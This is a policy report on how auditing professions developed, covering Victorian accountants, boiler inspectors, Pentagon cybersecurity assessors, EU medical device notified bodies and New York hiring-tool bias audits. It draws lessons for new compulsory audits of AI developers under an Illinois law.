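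According to Hansard (1967), the department recognised four bodies largely because the Cohen Committee had pointed to a list that the Treasury already used for other audits. The department gave few personal authorisations to people trained on the job. There were 58 in the five years to the end of 1960, according to Hansard's *Companies Act 1948 Auditors*.

The law first required audits 103 years before it required auditors to be qualified, and the lasting audit requirement of 1900 came 47 years before. The delay was less serious than it looks, because qualified accountants had dominated the audits of the largest companies since at least the 1880s. For those companies, the 1947 act mostly confirmed existing practice.

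### American accountants had an examination before a mandate

In the United States, accountants gained legal recognition before the federal government made any of their work compulsory. New York passed the first law in April 1896, and the Banking Law Journal printed it in *Certified public accountants. (C.P.A.)* (1896). The law created the title of certified public accountant (CPA) and made it an offence for anyone else to use it. The regents, who governed the state university, would set an examination and could appoint three examiners. They could also revoke a certificate "for sufficient cause" after a hearing. Uncertified accountants could keep working, but the journal, which supported the law, predicted that the public would treat them like quack doctors.

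New York had no CPAs to examine the first candidates, so it initially let any suitable person serve on the board and required examiners to be CPAs only after 1897. The regents had discretion to waive the examination for existing practitioners who had run a practice in the state for more than a year before the law passed and who applied within a year afterwards.

New York opened another such window in 1959, 63 years after it began examining accountants. According to Justia's *Requirements For A License As A Public Accountant* (2006), the state created a route to a licence as a "public accountant" for people who had built careers outside the examined profession and had spent six of the previous ten years in practice.

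The journal reported that almost every bank in the state had endorsed the law. Banks relied on accounts when deciding whether to lend, so they had good reason to want an easy way to tell competent accountants from bookkeepers with impressive titles. Other states passed similar laws, and by the mid-1920s all of them had one for CPAs.

### Congress considered using government auditors

After the stock market crash of 1929, Congress passed the Securities Act of 1933 to make companies selling new securities tell investors the truth. The drafters had studied English company law, according to a 1933 speech in the archives of the SEC (the Securities and Exchange Commission, which now regulates American securities markets). But early drafts called for an audit only if there was doubt about a company's figures, according to Fritz, the curator of an exhibition on accounting standards. Later, the drafters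 discussed at length whether audits would help investors and whether government employees should carry them out.

Colonel Arthur Carter, president of New York's society of CPAs, argued for private auditors before a Senate committee. The SEC Historical Society's *Richard C. Adkerson Gallery on the SEC Role in Accounting Standards Setting* quotes his exchange with Senator Barkley, who asked who audited the auditors. Carter replied, "Our conscience." Fritz lists him among those who most influenced the committee's decision to require independent accountants from outside the government. It probably helped that private accountants were already practising, while the government would have had to recruit its own.

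Later writers have disagreed about what this choice meant. Some thought it showed that Congress saw auditors as guardians of the public, and others that Congress wanted auditors to work in trust with management. Wiesen (1978) studied the legislative history for a commission on auditors' responsibilities, and the study's introduction concluded that both sides had exaggerated the significance of the choice.

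The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 then created the SEC and gave it power to require audited annual reports from listed companies. Together, the 1933 and 1934 acts gave an existing profession a great deal of guaranteed work. By 1933, New York had been examining accountants for 37 years, and that year's act accepted any independent public accountant, certified or not. The Korea Times' *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?*, by James and Chase Malackowski, who founded an AI assurance company, therefore overstates what Congress did when it argues that the two acts built a profession around company accounts.

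The acts did change how accountants thought about themselves. Maltby and Chandler cite a study of a leading American auditing textbook, first published in 1905. The textbook had always treated objectivity as important, but the word "independence" first appeared in the 1934 edition.

### A fraud that produced written standards

American auditors still had no agreed written standards in December 1938, when investigators discovered that the drug company McKesson & Robbins had invented about $19 million of the $87 million in assets on its books. Much of this was stock in warehouses that did not exist. The president was a convicted swindler living under a false name, and his brothers helped him forge the paperwork. The auditor, Price Waterhouse, had checked the documents but not visited the warehouses. Ordinary practice did not require a visit, and neither had the British judges in the Kingston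 case.

The main accountants' institute responded in 1939 by telling auditors to watch companies count their stock and to confirm debts directly with the customers who owed them. In 1941 the SEC began requiring auditors to state whether they had followed "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase Illinois later borrowed for its AI law. The institute's members approved a short list of general standards in 1948. Auditors wrote these standards half a century after the first CPA examination, and only after their own failures had shown them what they needed to check.

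Accountants also wanted to prevent Congress from going further. Maltby and Chandler describe research suggesting that audit committees, the groups of directors who oversee the auditor, spread after the fraud partly to avoid new laws. In the US Senate's *Investment Trusts and Investment Companies* (1940), a witness called Andrews assured senators that accountants had undertaken "to police our own profession" and knew of no ethical violation that had gone unpunished. Congress largely let accountants regulate themselves until 2002, when it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in response to the collapse of Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

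### Boiler inspectors worked for the people who paid for explosions

In the 1850s American steam boilers exploded at a rate of almost one every four days, according to HSB's *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler*. In 1865 the explosion of the steamboat Sultana killed more than 1,800 people. Many people called these disasters acts of God, and factory owners expected to lose a boiler and a worker or two from time to time.

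After a disastrous explosion in 1854, Manchester businesses that used steam formed an association to inspect boilers (Fitch, *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, c. 1916). The association did not compensate members if a boiler exploded anyway. In 1859 a British company became the first to combine inspections with insurance, and the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company brought the combination to the United States in 1866.

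Hartford inspected boilers before agreeing to insure them. By 1869 it had 2,500 boilers under its care and had accepted each one only after the owner put it in good repair, according to a company report in Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*. When a boiler in Providence suffered slight damage, Hartford sent an inspector at once and paid for the repairs.

An insurer has an unusually direct reason to find faults, because it pays for the ones it misses. Suppose it covers a boiler for $5,000, which Fitch gives as the customary amount until a few years before he wrote. If a $10 inspection cuts the yearly chance of an explosion from 1 in 200 to 1 in 500, the expected cost of claims falls from $25 to $10, and the insurer saves $5 after paying for the inspection. An auditor paid by the company it audits has to weigh reporting a problem against the risk of losing the client.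 A boiler insurer could also lose a client this way, but it had no reason to keep insuring a dangerous boiler.

Fitch's figures suggest that insurers took inspections seriously. They spent about half of all premiums on them, and he warned that any company that cut this spending sharply risked a much larger rise in claims. Over the ten years to 1915, inspectors recorded 1,685,920 defects and classed 184,240 of them as dangerous. The 1915 list includes 3,371 fractured plates and heads and 1,489 overloaded safety valves. New inspectors could learn from these records which faults to look for and how often they occurred, and insurers could compare the defects with the explosions that followed.

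But insurers cared only about losses up to the limit of their policies. In 1905 a boiler explosion and fire in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people and destroyed about $250,000 of property, 50 times the customary cover for one boiler. Some of the worst risks, including most railway locomotives, were not insured at all. Fitch reports that locomotive explosions became noticeably less frequent only after a federal commission began to regulate the design and inspection of locomotives.

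### The boiler code came before a common examination

Hartford wrote its own specifications for boilers, and HSB says that manufacturers quickly adopted them. States later made their own rules, which did not match. Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* quotes an official in the campaign for uniform laws who had seen a boiler with 22 stamps on it for different states' standards.

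The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published a model boiler code in 1915. By October 1916 it had set up a committee of representatives from states and cities that had adopted the code or were about to, according to ASME's *Standards and Certification Chronology*. Inspectors still faced different requirements in different places. On 2 December 1919, Ohio's chief boiler inspector, Carl Myers, and six colleagues from other jurisdictions founded the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors. Its purpose was to write uniform qualification and examination requirements for all states, according to the National Board's *Our First 100 Years*. (ASME's chronology dates the founding to February.) The National Board issued its first commission, a credential for individual inspectors, in 1921. It did not arrange its own training course until 1967.

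Insurers had employed boiler inspectors for 55 years before the first national credential appeared. This worked because insurers risked their own money on the inspectors' work. That gave them a reason to care whether the inspectors were competent, so outsiders didn't need to judge this themselves.

Fire insurers supported a similar approach to electricity. In 1894 an insurance investigator opened the Chicago laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical products so that nobody had to rely on the manufacturer's safety claims. Because it certified products rather than people, it did not have to decide who was qualified to sign an audit.

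### What came first, and what AI has

| | British company auditors | American company auditors | American boiler inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early source of work | Insolvencies, then voluntary audits | Voluntary audits | Insurers, from 1866 |
| Examination | 1871, in London | 1896, in New York | Common requirements from 1919 |
| Discipline | Censure by 1881 | Loss of title from 1896 | By the employer, then the states |
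| General written rules | Court rulings in the 1890s | 1939 to 1948 | 1915 |
| Lasting legal mandate | 1900 | 1933 and 1934 | State by state |

The order in which these professions developed varied a good deal, although the Malackowskis write that the sequence "never varies": people learn to measure a new technology, a profession forms around the measurement, and the market comes to trust it. Boiler inspectors had a technical code before a common examination, while American accountants had the examination more than 40 years before written standards. But all three groups had paying clients before a lasting mandate arrived, and the one mandate that came first, in 1844, failed within 12 years. Three cases can't establish a rule, particularly as all three professions survived, but they are a reason to doubt that the Illinois deadline will produce competent auditors by itself.

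AI auditing is better placed than company auditing was in 1844. Laboratories already test models for developers, and accounting firms know how to plan an audit and document evidence. This work could support people while they learn to audit, as bankruptcy work did for Victorian accountants. AI developers also have a reason to accept auditors, because audits can keep information confidential that publication would reveal. According to research that Maltby and Chandler describe, witnesses before 19th-century British committees tended to prefer compulsory audits to compulsory publication of accounts, which would have revealed too much to competitors. Brundage and colleagues make a similar case for AI audits, since many details that matter for safety are legitimately confidential.

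Firms that enter the market early may stay for a long time. Maltby and Chandler cite a ranking of British auditors in which four of the five leading firms in 1995 had predecessors in the top ten in 1891. The auditors that developers choose this month under the White House accord could gain a similar advantage.

The main thing AI auditing lacks is failures that people can count. If the Illinois act covered ten developers, a decade of annual audits would produce 100 reports, whereas Hartford had 2,500 boilers to learn from within three years. Boilers also exploded often enough to show which inspections had worked. The Illinois audits concern only catastrophic risks, and a developer could go for years without a catastrophe even with useless precautions, so its record would not show whether its auditor was competent.

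Boiler inspectors learned mainly from cracks and faulty valves. AI auditors could also learn something from smaller failures by counting skipped tests, safeguards that users bypassed, and unlogged releases. Engineers understood how a cracked plate leads to an explosion, but nobody yet knows how well a count of skipped tests would predict a catastrophe. An AI auditor could therefore become very good at finding faults that turn out not to matter much.

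Insurers are also less certain to support AI auditing than they were to support boiler inspection. Brundage and colleagues report that insurers have asked governments about excluding AI risks from their policies, and urge governments to resolve these requests quickly. An insurer that has excluded a risk has no financial reason to inspect it. Even an insurer that covered a developer for $50 million would lose only that much in a billion-dollar disaster, the same problem that Brockton exposed on a smaller scale.

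AI auditors will also have less time to write their rules. A boiler changed slowly after installation, so an inspection stayed useful for months. Brundage and colleagues warn that an AI audit's findings can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes its models and the software around them. They expect governance and safety culture to change more slowly, and suggest auditing those in depth periodically while continuously monitoring what changes faster. Early rules for AI auditors could start with the slower-changing parts, such as who has the authority to stop a release and what records the developer must keep, but they would leave out much of the technical work that makes these audits hard.

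## What happened when other recent laws required assessors who did not yet exist?

The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, planned to start requiring outside cybersecurity assessments from many of its contractors on 10 November 2026. It called this off in July, partly because there were too few assessors. The European Union had a similar shortage after it tightened its medical device rules in 2017, and it has moved the deadline for some existing devices from 2024 to 2028. Unlike Illinois, both had an official process for deciding who was competent to assess, but the process was slow and neither timetable allowed enough time for it.

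### How the Pentagon's chain of assessors works

Defense contractors often hold government information that is sensitive but not classified. Since 2016, the Department of Defense has required them to protect it with 110 security measures, such as multi-factor authentication. Contractors vouched for their own compliance, and in 2019 the department's inspector general found that they did not apply the measures consistently, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

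The department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 to check on them. Companies with the least sensitive information assess themselves, and the department's own staff assess those with the most sensitive. The shortage is at Level 2, the middle level, where most contractors holding defense-related information would need a certificate from an outside firm, renewed every three years.

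The Cyber AB, a non-profit, is the programme's only accreditation body. It authorises assessment firms, but only after government assessors have inspected each firm's own computer systems against the same 110 requirements. ISACA, a professional association, certifies individuals. Candidates start as certified professionals, who can help with an assessment but not make the final decisions, and then qualify as certified assessors. To lead a team, an assessor needs at least five years' experience in cybersecurity, five in management and three in assessment or auditing.

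Assessors also need a government background check. The Cyber AB (2026) says these checks take several months and have created a bottleneck, and it wants the department to accept commercial checks instead. It points out that contractors' own employees handle the same information without a government check.

Even with this many layers, the assessors still needed checking. After an audit, the department's inspector general (DoD OIG) recommended that The Cyber AB check employment records to confirm that firms employed the certified people they listed. It also recommended that firms lose their authorisation if they could not show that the people in charge of quality control had certificates.

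### A growing workforce and a much larger queue

The department took more than five years to put CMMC into contracts. Small companies objected to the complexity of the first version and the cost of outside assessments, so officials announced a simpler version in November 2021. They did not finalise it until October 2024. The rule that put CMMC into contracts took effect on 10 November 2025, starting with self-assessments, and compulsory outside assessments were due a year later. The Cyber AB says the firms and individuals who had signed up early waited through a three-year pause in rulemaking.

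According to GAO, there were 92 authorised firms and 633 certified assessors by December 2025, and 290 of the assessors could lead a team. Another 14 firms had passed the government's inspection and were waiting for authorisation, and 14 more were waiting for the inspection. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reported that the number of firms had reached 103 by May. In mid-August The Cyber AB counted more than 110 firms and 1,100 assessors. The number of assessors had risen by about three quarters in eight months, probably because a fixed date was finally approaching.

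But about 80,000 contractors needed Level 2 certification, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout*. Assessment firms had certified about 2,000 since early 2025, or 2.5% of them. A simple formula gives the time needed for the rest:

years to clear the queue = contractors still waiting ÷ (assessment teams × assessments per team per year)

CMMC's rules require at least three certified assessors on every assessment, so 1,100 assessors can form at most about 366 teams. How long the 78,000 waiting contractors will take to assess depends on how quickly each team works.

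| Assessments per team per year | Total per year | Years to clear the queue |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4,392 | 17.8 |
| 24 | 8,784 | 8.9 |
| 30 | 10,980 | 7.1 |

The speeds are assumptions, but the last row comes close to the estimate of 10,942 Level 2 certification assessments a year in DoD's responses to public comments. Reaching that number would require each team to finish an assessment every 12 days, weekends included. The table may overstate capacity because it assumes that every certified assessor works on assessments full time, or understate it because it leaves out growth in the workforce. The 80,000 contractors also did not all need a certificate on the first day, because the department planned to phase the requirement into contracts over three years.

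Contractors must also renew their certificates every three years, so keeping 80,000 of them certified takes about 26,700 assessments a year, or 73 for each of the 366 teams. At any speed in the table, the first certificates would expire years before the last contractors got theirs, so the queue would never clear.

The Cyber AB, which has an interest in sounding optimistic, expected to have enough assessors by the end of 2028. If the number of assessors kept rising by about 58 a month, as it did between December and August, there would be roughly 2,700 by then, enough for 900 teams of three. Each team would need to complete about 30 assessments a year just to keep up with renewals, which is possible but leaves very little spare capacity.

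Contractors that significantly change a certified system also need a complete new assessment. The Cyber AB warns that this discourages them from improving their security, and proposes letting assessors examine only what has changed. A similar rule would be much harder on AI developers because they change their models so often.

### What an assessment costs

The department estimated in 2021 that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768 depending on its type, according to GAO. PreVeil, a company that sells compliance software, puts the price of an outside assessment at $30,000 to $50,000. At those prices, assessing 80,000 companies would cost $2.4 billion to $4 billion every three years.

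Preparing for the assessment can cost more than the assessment itself. PreVeil, which sells a cheaper alternative, says contractors have typically paid consultants $40,000 to $70,000 for the documentation alone. The Cyber AB also went through the process, and its biggest costs included outside IT support, secure Microsoft licences and a practice assessment. More assessors would probably bring down assessment fees, but would do little to reduce preparation costs.

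### The Pentagon cancelled the November deadline

GAO warned in March 2026 that the department had no plan for a shortage of assessors. Officials replied that they could not control the private sector's capacity but could waive the requirement if necessary. GAO objected that waivers would not fix the shortage and could undermine the programme if officials used them often. The department agreed to work out a better approach.

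Four months later the Department of War suspended the requirement, so the phase due in November 2026 never began. In *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026), the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, acknowledged that there were not enough assessors to meet the November deadline. She put more weight on costs and bureaucracy, which she said were driving small businesses away. *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* (Stone, 2026) reported that industry executives had given the same warning. The legal blog Byte Back (2026) reported that a second memo told officials to remove outside assessments from new solicitations and existing contracts.

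The department gave a task force 60 days to review the programme and asked for public comments. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the department received more than 1,100 responses, over half of which supported the suspension. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps by late October. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, a security company's summary of that reporting, lists more consistent guidance for assessors, credit for work done under other security frameworks, and a narrower restart of outside assessments. The department had not approved any of these or set a new date.

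The comments also cast some doubt on the official explanation. Contractors complained about assessment fees, but Hive Systems reports that they frequently mentioned software licences, specialised systems, documentation, and confusion about which information needed protection. These are mostly costs of meeting security requirements that have applied for years. Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* likewise suggests that companies' difficulty meeting the existing standards was part of the reason for the halt. If so, many contractors would have failed an assessment in November even if there had been enough assessors.

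In the meantime the Pentagon relies mainly on self-assessments, the kind of check that had led it to create CMMC, along with some government inspections. Contractors' scores have reached a record high, but contractors themselves doubt that the scores are accurate, according to *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026). The Cyber AB admits that its own self-assessments were less rigorous than the outside assessments that followed, because staff are reluctant to report problems that might reflect badly on them.

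### Europe made its assessors qualify again

European manufacturers of medium- and high-risk medical devices have needed a certificate from a notified body since the 1990s. (The EU AI Act now requires one for some AI systems too.) The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. A certificate from any notified body was valid across the EU, although some national authorities supervised these bodies much more strictly than others.

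A scandal at Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, exposed the weaknesses of this arrangement. PIP filled implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified PIP's quality system and audited it for years. Its auditors relied heavily on documents that PIP controlled, as McKesson & Robbins's auditors had in the 1930s. PIP also knew when the auditors were coming and hid the evidence. French regulators discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then about 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants.

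In 2013 the European Commission tightened supervision under the existing law. Experts from the Commission and other member states joined national authorities in assessing notified bodies, and notified bodies began visiting factories unannounced. The number of notified bodies for medical devices fell from about 80 in 2012 to fewer than 60 within a few years. Authorities restricted or removed some, and others gave up the work.

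The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 went further and made every notified body apply again. Applicants had to employ their own clinical experts and show that their reviewers were qualified for each type of device they would assess. They could use outside specialists, but needed enough in-house expertise to judge the specialists' work. A joint European team then inspected each applicant, which had to fix any problems before its national authority could designate it.

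The EU opened applications in November 2017, and the first notified body qualified 14 months later, in January 2019. Only about 20 had qualified by May 2021, when the regulation began to apply. The number rose to 36 by the end of 2022 and to about 50 by 2025.

Demand for assessors grew while the supply was shrinking. The regulation brought some software and surgical instruments under review by notified bodies for the first time and required better clinical evidence. It also did not permanently exempt devices already on the market, so products that hospitals had used for decades needed new certificates.

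### Europe's certificates nearly all expired together

The regulation was due to apply in May 2020, but the EU postponed it by a year because of the pandemic. Certificates issued under the old rules could remain valid until May 2024 at the latest. Many manufacturers renewed theirs shortly before the new rules began. This made sense for each company, but it meant that most of the old certificates would expire at about the same time.

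In 2022 there were roughly 22,800 old certificates, and about 17,000 of them were due to expire in the first five months of 2024. By October 2022, notified bodies had received about 8,100 applications under the new regulation and issued just under 2,000 certificates. They estimated that they might have issued 7,000 by May 2024. A certificate typically took 13 to 18 months, so a manufacturer that applied much after the end of 2022 could easily miss the deadline. Hospitals risked losing safe devices that lacked valid certificates.

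Notified bodies must publish their standard fees, but each sets its own prices, so there is no single figure to compare with the price of a CMMC assessment. The total cost depends largely on how long the review takes and how much new clinical evidence the manufacturer has to collect.

The EU amended the law again in March 2023, about ten weeks after the Commission proposed the change. Manufacturers of most high-risk devices and implants now have until the end of 2027 to comply, and those of lower-risk devices have until the end of 2028. To get the extra time, a manufacturer had to apply to a notified body by May 2024 and sign an agreement with one by that September. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a broader reform that would end the fixed five-year limit on certificates and replace routine renewals with periodic reviews based on risk. This would reduce notified bodies' workload,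 which the extensions had only spread over more years.

### What caused the shortages

Late rules caused most of CMMC's early problems. The department recruited assessors in 2020, then spent years rewriting the requirements they would assess. It may rewrite them again, because the current version is based on a security standard that its publisher replaced in May 2024. The Cyber AB and its training arm told GAO that updating courses and examinations could take up to a year after officials finalise new rules. Europe published its regulation on time, but much of the detailed guidance came later, and the expert panels that review some of the riskiest devices did not start work until 2021.

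In Europe the main early bottleneck was accreditation. The notified bodies already existed and had staff, but could not issue new certificates until they requalified. The EU allowed three years between passing the regulation and applying it, and more than half of that time passed before the first notified body requalified. CMMC's accreditation was slow too, although adding all 28 firms waiting in December 2025 would have increased the number of firms by less than a third.

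In the American case, the shortage of assessors was worse than the shortage of firms. The 92 firms averaged about seven certified assessors each, enough for two teams. Illinois should not have a queue on this scale, since very few companies train models large enough to need an audit, but it could still have trouble finding even a few teams with the right mix of skills.

Companies in both cases also put off preparing. Defense contractors had been required to take the same 110 security measures since 2016. In Europe, 19 months before the deadline, manufacturers had submitted about 8,100 applications to replace 22,800 certificates. Some small manufacturers complained that no notified body would take them on, so not all of the delay was procrastination. But companies had also seen the EU postpone a deadline before, and those that waited for another extension got one.

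### Which remedies added capacity

| Remedy | Status | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Waiving CMMC assessments | Available since January 2025 | Reduces demand case by case |
| Suspending CMMC's outside assessments | July 2026 | Removes the date and gives people less reason to train |
| Two-person CMMC teams | Proposed by The Cyber AB | Up to 50% more teams from the same workforce |
| Commercial background checks | Proposed by The Cyber AB | Assessors could start work months earlier |
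| Postponing the EU regulation by a year | April 2020 | Moved the date |
| Designating more notified bodies | Since 2019 | Added capacity |
| Remote audits and reuse of old evidence | EU regulators encouraged both in 2022 | More certificates from the same staff |
| Extending the EU deadlines to 2027 and 2028 | March 2023 | Moved the date, but made companies apply |

Reducing CMMC teams from three assessors to two would cut the 17.8 years in the first row of the earlier table to just under 12, if each team worked as fast as before. That is still far too slow. The Cyber AB proposes the change mainly for simple cases, and a smaller team could well take longer or miss more problems.

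Europe's 2023 extension was better designed than the 2020 postponement. It gave notified bodies more time, and its requirement for applications and signed agreements let them see how much work was coming, so they could hire with some confidence. The Pentagon's suspension, by contrast, left assessors less sure of future work. About 80% of CMMC's assessment firms are small businesses, and they paid to meet the security standard themselves before they could sell any assessments. The Cyber AB says they could not survive another long break while officials rewrite the rules.

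Some demand has survived without the mandate. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that most contractors surveyed by Redspin, which sells CMMC services, were still working towards Level 2 certification or already had it. Companies that answer such a survey are probably keener on certification than average, but their answers suggest that assessors may keep some clients while the department decides whether to require outside assessments again.

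## What have the first compulsory audits of algorithms produced?

New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, and the largest online platforms in the European Union published their first compulsory audits at the end of 2024. Neither law requires official approval of auditors, the step that delayed the Pentagon's assessors and Europe's notified bodies, so a company can hire any auditor who fits a general description, as developers in Illinois will be able to. At least 11 firms have audited hiring tools for New York, and all 19 platforms and search engines in Europe's first round published an audit. But the public can learn very little from many of these audits. Some auditors made elementary mistakes, though vague rules, weak enforcement and missing data are at least as much to blame.

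### New York's audit is a short calculation

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using certain automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has examined them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tools.

The audit consists mainly of one calculation, which the auditor repeats for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The auditor first calculates the group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants that the tool advances. If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor uses the share of the group that scores above the median. The auditor then divides the group's rate by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio. Suppose the tool advances 100 of 200 men and 66 of 150 women. The selection rates are 0.50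 and 0.44, so the women's impact ratio is 0.44 ÷ 0.50 = 0.88.

American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. New York sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply with the local law, although it might be breaking others.

The city defines an independent auditor by impartiality. The auditor must be capable of objective judgement, must not have helped to develop or use the tool, and must have no financial stake in the employer or the vendor. There is no licence, examination or register, and no equivalent of the "demonstrated competence" that Illinois requires. The fixed formula makes the lack of a competence requirement less risky, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access to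 the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### Most employers published nothing

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. The students and researchers found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had published an audit.

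The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether their use of a tool meets these conditions. Two companies could use identical software, and one could be exempt because its recruiters' opinions count for slightly more. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, has decided that it's exempt, or doesn't use such a tool. The researchers call this null compliance. Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

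The published audits were suspiciously favourable. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. This may have been sensible, because the researchers put the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case could cost an employer much more, and a published audit could be used as evidence against it.

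These results reflect a law that let employers decide whether it applied to them and gave them a reason to decide that it didn't. Illinois has avoided much of this problem by defining large developers by revenue and computing power, which are harder to dispute than the weight a recruiter gives to a score. The auditors are not at fault, since even an excellent one cannot make a client publish.

### Some auditors got the arithmetic wrong

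The published audits are better evidence of competence. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours collecting 116 of them, from 44 reports that had appeared by early November 2024. Three firms, Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI, produced more than half of the reports. The results were less flattering than in the earlier study: 53% of audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. (One low ratio is enough to put an audit in this group, and an audit contains many ratios.)

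In some audits, a group's selection rate did not equal the number selected divided by the number who applied, although all three figures were in the same table. This is hard to excuse, because the calculation needs no judgement and a second reader could have caught the mistake. A second problem is more ambiguous. In 54% of audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which can't happen if the auditor always divides by the highest rate. Gerchick and colleagues found that auditors mostly disagreed about which groups to include when looking for the highest rate. The rules let them leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, so the formula could be applied in more than one way.

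Auditors may use "test data" when an employer has too little real data for a statistically meaningful audit. About 16% of the reports used it. Some of these audits gave fictitious applicants scores from a random number generator, so any difference between the groups was due to chance, not the tool. A competent auditor should have seen that this was pointless. But the city defines test data as data that isn't historical, so the method may have been legal.

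Missing data was a bigger problem, and auditors could do less about it. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. In the earlier example, suppose another 30 people applied without giving their sex. If all of them were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 66 ÷ 180, or about 0.37. If it advanced them all, the rate would be 96 ÷ 180, or about 0.53. With the men's rate unchanged, the women's impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.73 to 1.07, so a tool with a reported ratio of 0.88 might violate the four-fifths rule.

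Gerchick and colleagues calculated the same bounds for the real audits that disclosed how many people were missing. In the unlikely worst case, where all the missing applicants belonged to the group in question, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. When they instead divided the missing applicants among the groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, the figure fell to 28%, which is still far too high to treat these audits as proof that a tool is fair.

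An employer's audit may also use little or none of that employer's data, because the rules let auditors pool results from several employers that use the same tool. Those employers may set different cut-off scores, so a tool that treats groups fairly at one company may not do so at another. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe similar difficulties with data and metrics in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. They work for Eticas.ai, an audit firm that built software to run the required tests. Software can do the calculation, but auditors still need the skill to notice when the result is meaningless, and New York did not require them to have it.

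### The city found one violation and the state found 17

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit that called this enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found 17 potential cases at the same companies, as *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports.

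In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt, whose firm, DCI, performs these audits, write that these cases concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, their data and methods, and whether the results were public. The department could have consulted technical experts elsewhere in city government but largely had not. It had also chosen the 32 companies it reviewed from researchers' lists of employers with published audits, so the review could not have caught an employer that published nothing.

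The department mostly waited for complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff tried to make complaints through the city's telephone line, most of their calls never reached the department, and an operator told one caller to complain to the employer supposedly breaking the law.

In response, the department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to consult technical experts, review audits more carefully and check that employers repeat them every year. But it cited limited resources and declined to set up a process for finding violations that no one has complained about, or to investigate all the potential violations that the Comptroller had found. An employer that hired a careless auditor in 2023 still faces little risk of a penalty. The City of New York's latest law on the subject, *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), requires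 a study of how these tools affect employees.

No one can say how many of New York's auditors are incompetent, because the researchers worked from published documents, not the underlying data, and the one public body with a duty to check the audits rarely looked at them closely.

### Europe gives its auditors a much harder job

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks compliance with dozens of duties. Some are narrow, such as having a contact point for users. The broadest require a platform to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to public health, fundamental rights and civic debate.

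Auditors must have proven expertise in risk management and the technical competence to audit algorithms, but no public authority examines or licenses them. The platform itself checks its auditor's capability and independence, following steps in a delegated regulation, which contains detailed rules from the European Commission. EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act* describes these steps.

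The regulation also sets out how audits are conducted. The platform gives the auditor its internal benchmarks, and the auditor sets criteria, examines the platform's controls and analyses whether the platform, including its algorithms, complies. If reasonable doubts remain, the auditor must run tests. Deloitte, which performs some of these audits, notes that the conclusion must provide reasonable assurance. For each duty, the auditor reaches a positive, positive-with-comments or negative conclusion, and recommends improvements unless it is fully positive. The European Commission expected the findings to inform its own supervision.

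Three of the Big Four accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, won 17 of the first 19 DSA audits, according to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). EY alone audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat. Only AliExpress and X changed auditors for the second round, and Google reappointed EY for all its services. The large firms' success is unsurprising, because a platform with dozens of duties to audit needs a team that can plan and document a big job. Specialists had more room in New York, where the audit is a short calculation.

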